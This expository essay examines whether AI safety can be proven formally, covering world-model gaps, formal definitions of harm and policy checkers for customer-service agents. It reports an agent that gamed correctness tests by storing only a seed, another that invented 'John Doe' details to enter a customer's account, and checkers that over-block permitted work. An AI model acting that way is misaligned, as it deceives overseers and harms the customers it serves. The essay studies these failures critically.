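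Dalrymple and colleagues suggest taking the uncertainty of the world model into account. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and at each step the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε. A system that provably meets the specification according to the model will then meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, but only about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand. People have to estimate ε from experience with the model, since the proof doesn't supply it, and they have little experience of rare disasters.

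### The moon over Greenland

On October 5, 1960, radar reflections from the rising moon led the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, to report a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report, because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

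In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that a proof that the program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Every program works with a model that includes some features of the world and leaves out the rest. For example, traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles by their metal may never detect a bicycle. A proof relates the program to the model. Logicians have an exact theory of that relation, but Smith pointed out that nobody has a comparable theory of how a model relates to the world. At Thule, a proof would have left out the moon, as the program did, because the designers hadn't thought of it.

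The false alarm also illustrates the relevance problem. Few engineers would include Khrushchev's travel plans in a model of a radar station, but the people at the meeting could use them as evidence.

Even without a theory, we can get evidence about a model by using it and seeing where it goes wrong. Smith agreed that people learn this way, as long as they can recover from small mistakes. They have no time to recover when a system launches missiles within seconds.

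In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued more generally, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, that no proof can guarantee what a physical process will do, including a program running on a computer. In his view, we can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object. The article caused an angry dispute. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, complained that Fetzer had misrepresented the goal of verification as an absolute guarantee.

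Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes the literal claim that verifying a real program is impossible. Every program on every machine meets a logically true specification, such as "the machine stops or it doesn't stop", and the proof takes one step. But such a specification accepts every possible history, including the disasters, so R ⊆ I fails as badly as it can.

The two sides were closer than they sounded. Fetzer insisted during the dispute that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft response to the controversy, describes it in the same way. His example is a program that controls landings at an airport, which could have two specifications:

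- The program clears an airplane to land only after the previous one has left the runway.
- The airplanes land safely.

The first is about the program's inputs and outputs, so whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. We can prove the second only within a theory of airplanes and pilots. In that theory, we have to assume, among other things, that the sensors and the radio work, that pilots obey, and that no airplane arrives without contacting the tower.

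Fetzer and McCarthy could therefore agree that a proof of safe landings depends on such assumptions. McCarthy still thought the proof was worth having. He wrote that computer-checked proofs could already greatly increase confidence in a system, and he expected many software contracts to require them one day.

### A store that doesn't store

A key-value store is a simple database in which a client saves each value under a key, such as an address under a customer number, and can retrieve it later. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that had to make one faster. Its version handled about six times as many requests per second and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The test program had generated the values from a starting number, or seed, by a fixed rule. The agent's version kept only the seed and recomputed each value when the test read it.

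Suppose the rule produces the value f(s, k) from the seed s and the key k. If a real client saves "12 Elm Street" under key 17, the store will return the useless value f(s, 17) instead of the address.

Krentsel and colleagues find both gaps here. Nobody had stated that the store must keep whatever a client supplies, and the test data was predictable, as real data isn't. A proof could have missed the problem as easily as the tests did. Suppose we close only the requirement gap, by adding:

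- A request for key k returns the value that the client last saved under k.

If the world model still contains only clients that save f(s, k) under k, the agent's store provably meets this requirement. If we instead close only the model gap, by letting clients save any value, and require only that the store answer every request quickly, a store that always answers "0" provably passes. To exclude both stores, we have to let clients save any value and also impose the first requirement.

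Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to write down that a store must store things. A human engineer would probably have rejected the agent's version regardless of its speed, because what a store is for is common sense among engineers.

Engineers have always worked with imperfect models, often successfully. Dalrymple and colleagues cite estimates that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of bridges later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Unlike a bridge, an agent that tries thousands of designs and keeps the highest-scoring ones is likely to find an omission in the model if exploiting it raises the score. Krentsel and colleagues call this reward hacking. They also mention evaluations of AI agents, reported in July 2026, that wrongly assumed that the agents were isolated from the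 outside world.

### Can anyone certify that the gaps are closed?

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. For the requirement gap, we would have to show that the specification agrees with people's judgment in every relevant case. People can often judge a case when they see it without being able to state the rule they're using. They also change their minds. A company's agent may pay out a large refund before the company realizes that somebody should approve such refunds. A program that predicts people's judgments wouldn't show that the specification agrees with them in every case, because it could match every recorded judgment and still be wrong about the next one.

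To close the model gap, we would have to show that the world model includes everything that could affect the outcome. No proof within the model can show this, because it can't cover what the model leaves out. Adding more detail gives us a larger model, which could also leave something out. We could test the system in the real world instead, but some conditions, such as large power failures, are too dangerous or expensive to try, and others don't exist yet. Using a system can also change its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people might drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them, so a million safe miles this year might not be strong evidence that the cars will be safe next year.

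As Krentsel and colleagues note, McCarthy described a closely related difficulty, which he called the qualification problem. Nobody can list everything that might stop a car from starting, and the same is true of everything that might falsify the assumptions of a safety proof. If there is a potato in the tail pipe, a proof that the car will start is still valid, but one of its premises is false.

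An adder for 8-bit numbers is an exception. Its inputs x and y range from 0 to 255, and its output should be the remainder when x + y is divided by 256. For example, 200 and 100 should give 44. A model can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs, along with fixed rules for how the circuit's logic gates behave. If the correct remainder is all anyone wants from the adder, the specification states it exactly. We can then certify both gaps as closed, but only for this property. To show that a real chip adds fast enough, or still works when it is hot, we would need a larger specification and a larger model, which could have gaps of their own.

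The argument is sound, but it refutes only a claim of certainty. It doesn't show that proofs about the real world are useless, because a gap that nobody can certify as closed may still be closed, or too small to matter. No proof shows that a scientific theory includes everything relevant either, yet people rely on such theories with good reason. To judge a particular proof, we have to ask how much evidence there is for its world model and specification, and how bad the result would be if they were wrong.

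### Must the model be complete?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, is skeptical about how much such proofs can achieve. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that the guaranteed safe AI proposal only replaces the problem of convincing him that a system is safe with the problem of convincing him that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He adds that a neural network with even a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools.

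The size of the network matters less if the verifier checks only what the AI system proposes to do, which Dalrymple and colleagues allow. A plan for running a power grid may be simple enough to check even if nobody understands the network that produced it.

The objection about the world model is more serious. One of several replies is that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is true, and making them explicit helps other people find mistakes. But a written list of threats also does this, usually with much less work, so the reply doesn't show that a formal model is worth the effort.

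They also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity. This doesn't follow, because a safety proof needs a more complete model than a plan does. A burglar only has to know about one unlocked window, but a proof that the house is secure has to cover every way in.

Their best reply is that the model doesn't have to be complete, because it can err on the safe side. The proof about safe following distances already does this by covering any braking by the car in front up to a fixed limit. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to treat human behavior in general the same way, by specifying a set of things people might do and verifying the system against each one.

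M may be much larger than W, as long as it contains W, but a larger M makes M ⊆ R harder to prove. For example, if we let the car in front stop instantly, the car behind has to keep farther back. If we also let cars fall from overhead bridges, no distance is safe.

So the proof doesn't need an exact model, but the critics are right that the claim W ⊆ M needs evidence from outside the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues' own definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, so the model can omit details but not a relevant kind of event.

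Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring machines that make DNA to verify that each sequence is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics have argued that we would have to simulate an entire human body.

A defender can answer that a cautious model needs much less than a simulated body. To show that a virus can't infect people, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This check would reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require anyone to predict the course of an illness. It may err on the safe side for viruses, but it would miss other ways DNA can do harm, such as enabling a bacterium to make a toxin. A more realistic goal is a machine that provably refuses to make anything on a fixed list of known pathogens, though it would protect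 people only against those pathogens.

Because W ⊆ M may fail, Dalrymple et al. and Krentsel et al. both want to monitor the system while it runs. If something happens that the model doesn't allow, a simpler and more cautious controller can take over. Monitoring is useful even after a proof because it checks the proof's premises. In effect, "the model is adequate" becomes a default that an observation can defeat. This helps only if the sensors can detect the discrepancy while there is still time to act.

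### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding the Safeguarded AI program, an attempt to put these ideas into practice. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Another aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

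The program changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the program's director, explains that ARIA had been about to select a team to develop specialized AI for this work but dropped the plan. Each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general-purpose AI would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA decided to concentrate on tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs, and to use them for a wider range of problems. For a first demonstration, he favored a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use.

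In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised program thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann reports that £18 million moved from training AI models to building tools. She adds that the direction changed partly because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier American program in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

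Neither reason is that gatekeepers were found not to work. But the program now begins with software, where the model gap is likely to be smaller because people designed the machines it runs on. This also brings the program closer to one of its critics, Hatfield-Dodds, who broadly favors using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

Dalrymple expects proofs to be much harder for an AI system to cheat on than tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. This holds for the cases the model includes, but the key-value store shows how a system can exploit cases the model leaves out. Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, and people will have to audit them carefully.

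### Proofs for every client

Even a proof about software needs a description of the software's surroundings, because other programs use it. OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and a company called Theorem, has an AI agent prove that open-source libraries don't crash. (A library is a collection of functions that other programs, its clients, can call.) The project saves effort by reusing short test programs that developers have already written to feed random data into their libraries. Lim and colleagues report that it has covered 239 of these test programs, from 123 libraries, and found hundreds of bugs.

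"Never crashes" is a weak requirement, since a program that does nothing meets it. OSS-Verify therefore penalizes the agent for changing a library's code and keeps a record of every change for people to audit.

Lim and colleagues are more concerned about a system's surroundings. Their example is a library that opens a piece of data, reads from it and closes it. The test program reads only once, and the agent can prove that this never causes a crash. But suppose a client opens 64 bytes of data, reads 40 of them and then asks for another 40. Only 24 are left, but the library compares the request with the total of 64, so it copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the data. The proof is correct, but its model includes only clients that read once.

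Their remedy is a test program that can make any sequence of calls that the library's rules permit. AI agents extract the rules from the code and documentation, and use temporal logic to express those about the order of calls. For example, a client that has closed the data may not read again until it has opened some more. A proof about this test program would cover every client that follows the rules, so it would apply the idea of erring on the safe side to software.

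Lim and colleagues built such test programs for 29 libraries. The new programs use an average of 89.3 percent of a library's functions, compared with 22.1 percent for the old ones. These percentages count the functions used, not the ways of combining them. The proofs don't exist yet, and Lim and colleagues have published the test programs as a challenge for others. The proofs will be harder to find because the sequences can be of any length, so the agent has to discover a property that every permitted call preserves. For example, the reading position might never pass the end of the data.

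This work narrows the model gap by making explicit what a proof assumes about clients. The proof still doesn't cover a client that breaks the rules. People also have to review the rules, because the agents may have misread the documentation, and this limits how large a library the method can handle. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because each has more than 2,000 functions, too many for anyone to review the test program properly. Both libraries encrypt internet connections, so a proof about them would be especially valuable.

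## Can "do no harm" be written as a formal specification?

A program can run without crashing and still harm someone, for example by emptying their bank account. Above all, people want an AI system not to hurt anyone, and that demand is much older than computers. The Hippocratic Oath commits doctors to do no harm. In Isaac Asimov's robot stories, the First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm.

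In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni took Asimov's law as the title of a paper, *The First Law of Robotics*. They gave a planning program conditions that it must not disturb, whatever its goal. Suppose a hospital asks such a program to free up disk space, on condition that it keeps this sentence true:

- patientrecord(f) → stored(f)

In words, every patient record is in storage. The planner rejects any plan with a step that makes this sentence false, so it has to delete something else. Weld and Etzioni also allowed a weaker kind of condition, which a plan may make false as long as the condition is true again by the end.

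A planner can check such conditions mechanically if its axioms list the effects of every action. But the conditions only list harms that somebody thought of in advance, such as losing patient records, and don't define harm itself. If that person forgot about the appointment calendar, the program may delete it. A list of conditions is also little help with surgery, which disturbs much that people normally want left alone. To judge whether an operation harmed a patient, people ask how she would have fared without it.

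### Two treatments with the same death rate

Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the idea into a formula. If the patient cares only about the outcome, it takes this form:

- h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here a is what the doctor did, y is the outcome, and U measures how good an outcome is for the patient. The sum runs over every outcome y* that might have followed if the doctor had taken a default action instead, such as giving no treatment. P(y* | a, y) is the probability of y* under that default action, given what actually happened. Because of the "max", a chance that the patient would have done worse doesn't cancel a chance that she would have done better.

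Their example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the others. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, 100 patients fare like this:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
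| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Expected harm per patient | 0 | 0.1 |

Both treatments save 30 lives on balance, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have recovered.

The 10 in the table assumes that half of the 20 patients whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. A clinical trial would show only that 50 percent of patients survive untreated and 80 percent survive with either treatment. If all 20 would have died anyway, the harm is 0, and if all 20 would have recovered, it is 0.2. Counting survivors can't determine the harm, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave her untreated. Even an autopsy that shows the treatment killed a man can't show whether he would have recovered without it. The number has to come from a causal model, which describes how each patient would respond to each action.

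To use the formula in decisions, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from the value of the outcome. They tried this on a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default. Compared with the most effective dose, a somewhat lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90 percent and the improvement in symptoms by only 2 percent.

This trade-off is worthwhile, but it violates "do no harm" taken literally. In that model, every dose has some chance of leaving a patient worse off than no drug would, so only a dose of zero has zero expected harm, and the rule would forbid the drug. A usable specification therefore needs to say how much weight harm gets relative to benefit, and the definition doesn't determine that weight, λ.

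A reward that penalizes deaths after treatment 2 more heavily cannot fully replace the causal model. Richens and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that any reward based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes will favor needless harm after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. For example, treatment 1 might become the one that kills and treatment 2 the one that sometimes does nothing, while both recovery rates stay at 80 percent. The reward with the heavier penalty would still favor treatment 1. A designer could correct it, but only after discovering what had changed.

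### A missed tumor

The choice of default action causes trouble too. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than her illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula compares her outcome with itself, and the harm is 0. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that the doctor clearly did harm her, though by accident. They replace the default action with a default utility d, a level of well-being below which a person can count as harmed. Doing x harms someone if:

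1. The actual outcome o is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
2. For some alternative x′ and some outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the untreated illness rates 0.8, the allergic reaction rates 0.2, and the default d is 0.8. The patient's outcome is below the default, and it is 0.2 rather than 0.8 because the doctor prescribed the drug rather than withholding it. The doctor therefore harmed her, even though the prescription was reasonable.

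Another of their cases shows how much depends on d. A system that reads brain scans is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumor, and he dies. Suppose death is rated 0 and life after surgery 0.9. The family can argue that a human would probably have found the tumor, so d is 0.9 and the system harmed him. The hospital can argue that using the system is the best policy and that patients can expect only what this policy delivers, including its occasional mistakes. That amounts to setting d at 0 for this patient, so condition 1 fails.

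Both sides agree on the facts but reach opposite verdicts using the same definition. Beckers and colleagues regard this as a merit because it makes clear what the sides disagree about, but they offer no general method for choosing the default.

A default does help separate harm from a mere failure to benefit. A waiter in the United States can reasonably expect a tip, so a customer who leaves nothing harms him, but the same customer does no harm in countries where nobody expects tips. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives a quantitative version, which measures how far the actual outcome falls below the default or the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. On the family's view, the missed tumor caused a harm of 0.9. If surgery could have given the patient only a few bad months, worth 0.3, the harm would be 0.3.

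The word "caused" in condition 2 must also cover harms that would have happened anyway. If a man dies of a heart attack an instant before a cannonball hits him, the heart attack harmed him, although he would have died without it. Beckers and colleagues therefore allow us to hold some actual facts fixed when we imagine the alternative. Here we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him, so without the heart attack he lives.

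They apply this to an automated car that finds a stationary car in its path. The car's rules give the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, but the collision is 8 seconds away, so the car steers into the safety fence, which injures him. Suppose no injury scores 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and the collision 0, and the default is no injury. If we keep fixed that the collision didn't happen, Bob would have been unhurt had the car not steered into the fence, so the car harmed him. But he would actually have hit the stationary car, so the case doesn't meet a further condition for what Beckers and colleagues call strict harm. The manufacturer can admit that the car harmed Bob and argue that it prevented something worse.

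Bob replies that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes "alert Bob" as an option, and he really could have swerved, the car did strictly harm him. Whoever chooses the model's options can therefore change the verdict without changing any fact about the accident.

In a later version of their paper, Richens and colleagues respond that the rival definition counts some harmless actions as harmful. They add that it is too hard to compute for anything but simple models, so it can't handle their model of drug doses. Beckers and colleagues concede that it is hard to compute in general but expect the models people need in practice to be small.

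### Does medicine show that harm can't be specified?

Both definitions need a causal model, a default and a scale of value. The causal model may be the hardest of these to supply for an AI agent. Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that nobody has specified a complete model of the tools and surroundings that current agents work with. A pharmacologist can estimate how patients respond to a dose, but an agent that negotiates by email would need a model of how the other side would have answered a different message.

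Some philosophers would give up on the concept of harm. Beckers and colleagues quote Bradley, who called it a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions. Their definition answers several of the puzzles that led him to this view, but partly by letting the modeler choose the default.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, a short report on work in progress, argues from medicine. If doctors haven't managed to specify harm fully after thousands of years, it is hard to see how anyone could do so for an AI system that acts in an open world. Young also states a theorem. Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful, and S the specification. If O is ambiguous or depends on context, then:

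- I(O; S) < H(O)

H(O) is the amount of uncertainty about O, and I(O; S) is how much of it the specification removes. So the formula means that the specification always leaves some uncertainty.

The theorem adds little to the medical argument. By definition, I(O; S) equals H(O) minus the uncertainty about O that remains once S is known, so the inequality holds exactly when some uncertainty remains, which is what Young set out to show. That is very plausible for harm, but the evidence for it comes from the history of medicine rather than from the theorem.

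An incomplete specification may still be safe enough to use, and Young's measure doesn't capture this. Suppose half of all cases are harmful. A specification that correctly classifies 90 percent of harmful cases and 90 percent of harmless ones removes 53 percent of the uncertainty. One that catches every harmful case but also rejects half of the harmless ones removes only 31 percent. A hospital might well prefer the second, because the first misses one in ten harmful cases.

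Young proposes physical limits on a robot's speed, force and reach, which work like a circuit breaker and don't depend on the software. A robot with a weak grip can't crush anyone's hand, although it can still give a patient the wrong pills.

### A refund to the original card

Engineers often replace harm with something much narrower that they can define exactly. One example is memory safety, which requires a program to use only the memory set aside for it. The library that copied 16 bytes too many broke this rule, whether or not anyone was harmed.

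An AI agent that serves customers can have such rules too. One benchmark's policy for an online shop requires that the credit for a canceled order go only to the original payment source. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, describe a system that turns policies like this into checkers. In its most rigorous form, it works as follows:

1. A language model translates each rule into Lean, a language for programs and proofs that a computer can check. The refund rule becomes a sentence like "a refund is allowed if and only if its target is the order's payment source".
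2. The model writes a checker, a small program that compares the two accounts.
3. It writes a proof that the checker's verdict agrees with the formal rule for every possible input, and Lean checks the proof.
4. When the agent tries to cancel an order, the system holds the action back, looks up the two accounts and runs the checker. If they differ, it blocks the refund and tells the agent why.

People then have to review only the formal rules, not the checkers, but they can't skip that review. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a test in which GPT-4o, now an old model, translated planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were grammatical 96.1 percent of the time but correct 24.8 percent of the time.

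Bhat and colleagues tested their checkers on a small open model, Qwen3-30B, in simulated customer service for a phone company. Without checkers, the model's success rate was 32 percent. Checkers written from the policy alone raised this to 42 percent, and further rules drawn from a small set of recorded runs raised it to 71 percent. With checks on whether the agent had done everything the customer's request required, it reached 88 percent. A version with Lean proofs reached 84 percent.

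The recorded runs helped because the policy was incomplete. For instance, it allowed a top-up of at most 2 gigabytes of data, but the tasks required exactly 2. Even a checker proven to enforce the policy correctly would have approved 1 gigabyte. The researchers found this small gap in the requirements by watching the agent.

For the refund rule, the proof covers only the comparison of two accounts. It doesn't cover the lookup in step 4, which may rely on a language model, although Bhat and colleagues found no lookup errors in about 14,600 actions by agents. It also doesn't show that the money should go to the original card. Suppose a customer has canceled a stolen card. The agent refunds that card, the checker approves, and she may have trouble getting her money. The checker's records would show no problem, so the shop would learn of it only when she complained. The benefit of the rule is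 that no fraudster can talk the agent into sending the money to another account.

### What does caution cost?

A shop could avoid that mistake by forbidding more than necessary, such as by blocking every refund unless the bank confirms that the card is still active. Wrongly blocked refunds are easier to notice, because customers will complain. But blocking an action can also cause harm. If a pharmacy's agent withholds insulin because it can't confirm a prescription, and the default is that the patient has her insulin, the agent harms her by Beckers and colleagues' definition, under which a failure to act can be a cause.

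Vague policies make this worse. On a general safety test, Bhat and colleagues' policy checkers raised the share of safe behavior from 49 to 58 percent, but the agents became less helpful with tasks they could have done safely. One rule barred agents from using tools before they had "the necessary information", and the checkers interpreted such rules strictly.

Dantas and colleagues report that in one study, a checker blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both successfully and safely. They list "enforcement reduces safe success" among the field's main claims but give the evidence for it their lowest rating.

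The study is Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, and its results don't support that claim. Two small open models handled requests to an airline and a shop. In one condition they acted freely, and in another, a second copy of the same model checked each action against the policy:

| Model and task | Completed, without → with checker | Completed safely, without → with checker |
|---|---|---|
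| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

The rate of safe success was close to zero without a checker, and adding one raised it slightly or left it unchanged. The overall completion rate fell noticeably in only one case, by about as much as the results varied from run to run. The checker clearly increased the computing needed, as planning and checking together used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as planning alone.

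The 94 percent is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B's work for the shop, where an audit found made-up or unsupported data, mostly identifiers, in 93.7 percent of the runs. In one run without a checker, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345 and got into an account. The checker probably missed most such violations. Sah and colleagues point out that a model reading a proposed action has trouble telling where an identifier came from. They suggest a program that rejects any identifier that didn't come from an earlier lookup, which would be another narrow rule with an exact meaning.

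Caution may reduce an agent's usefulness only slightly when the agent has a permitted way to reach its goal. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that makes the model produce a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and the usefulness score rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. But when a customer's card has been canceled, the rule about payment sources leaves the agent no permitted way to pay her.

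### Leaving the norm in words

The remaining option is to leave "avoid harm" in ordinary language and train a model to interpret it. This doesn't require a list of principles, so it suits anyone who agrees with the particularists that no finite list covers every case. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies mainly on the model's judgment and adds a few rules that no argument is supposed to override.

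According to the constitution, rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder to talk a model out of. But nobody can foresee every situation, and following a rule rigidly can defeat its purpose. Anthropic therefore keeps fixed rules mainly for cases where a mistake would be severe enough that predictability matters more than flexibility.

Other considerations can't outweigh those rules, but the rules are still open-textured English sentences, so the model has to judge whether a request falls under them. Dantas and colleagues point out that the written principles used to train a model in an earlier method, Constitutional AI (2022), have no formal meaning and may conflict, so nobody can prove that the model complies with any of them. Developers can only test how it behaves in a sample of cases.

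A model with good judgment would probably see that the customer with the canceled card needs her refund sent elsewhere. A fraudster who tells the same story might get a refund too. Such failures are hard to find because each decision may look reasonable on its own. The shop would have to compare many decisions and look for customers in the same position whom the model treated differently because of how they worded their requests.

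A shop can combine these methods by letting the model talk to customers and propose refunds, putting the checker between the model and the payment system, and sending every blocked case to an employee. The proof then covers the comparison of accounts in every automatic refund. The fraudster has to convince the employee, who can ask the bank whether anyone reported the card stolen.
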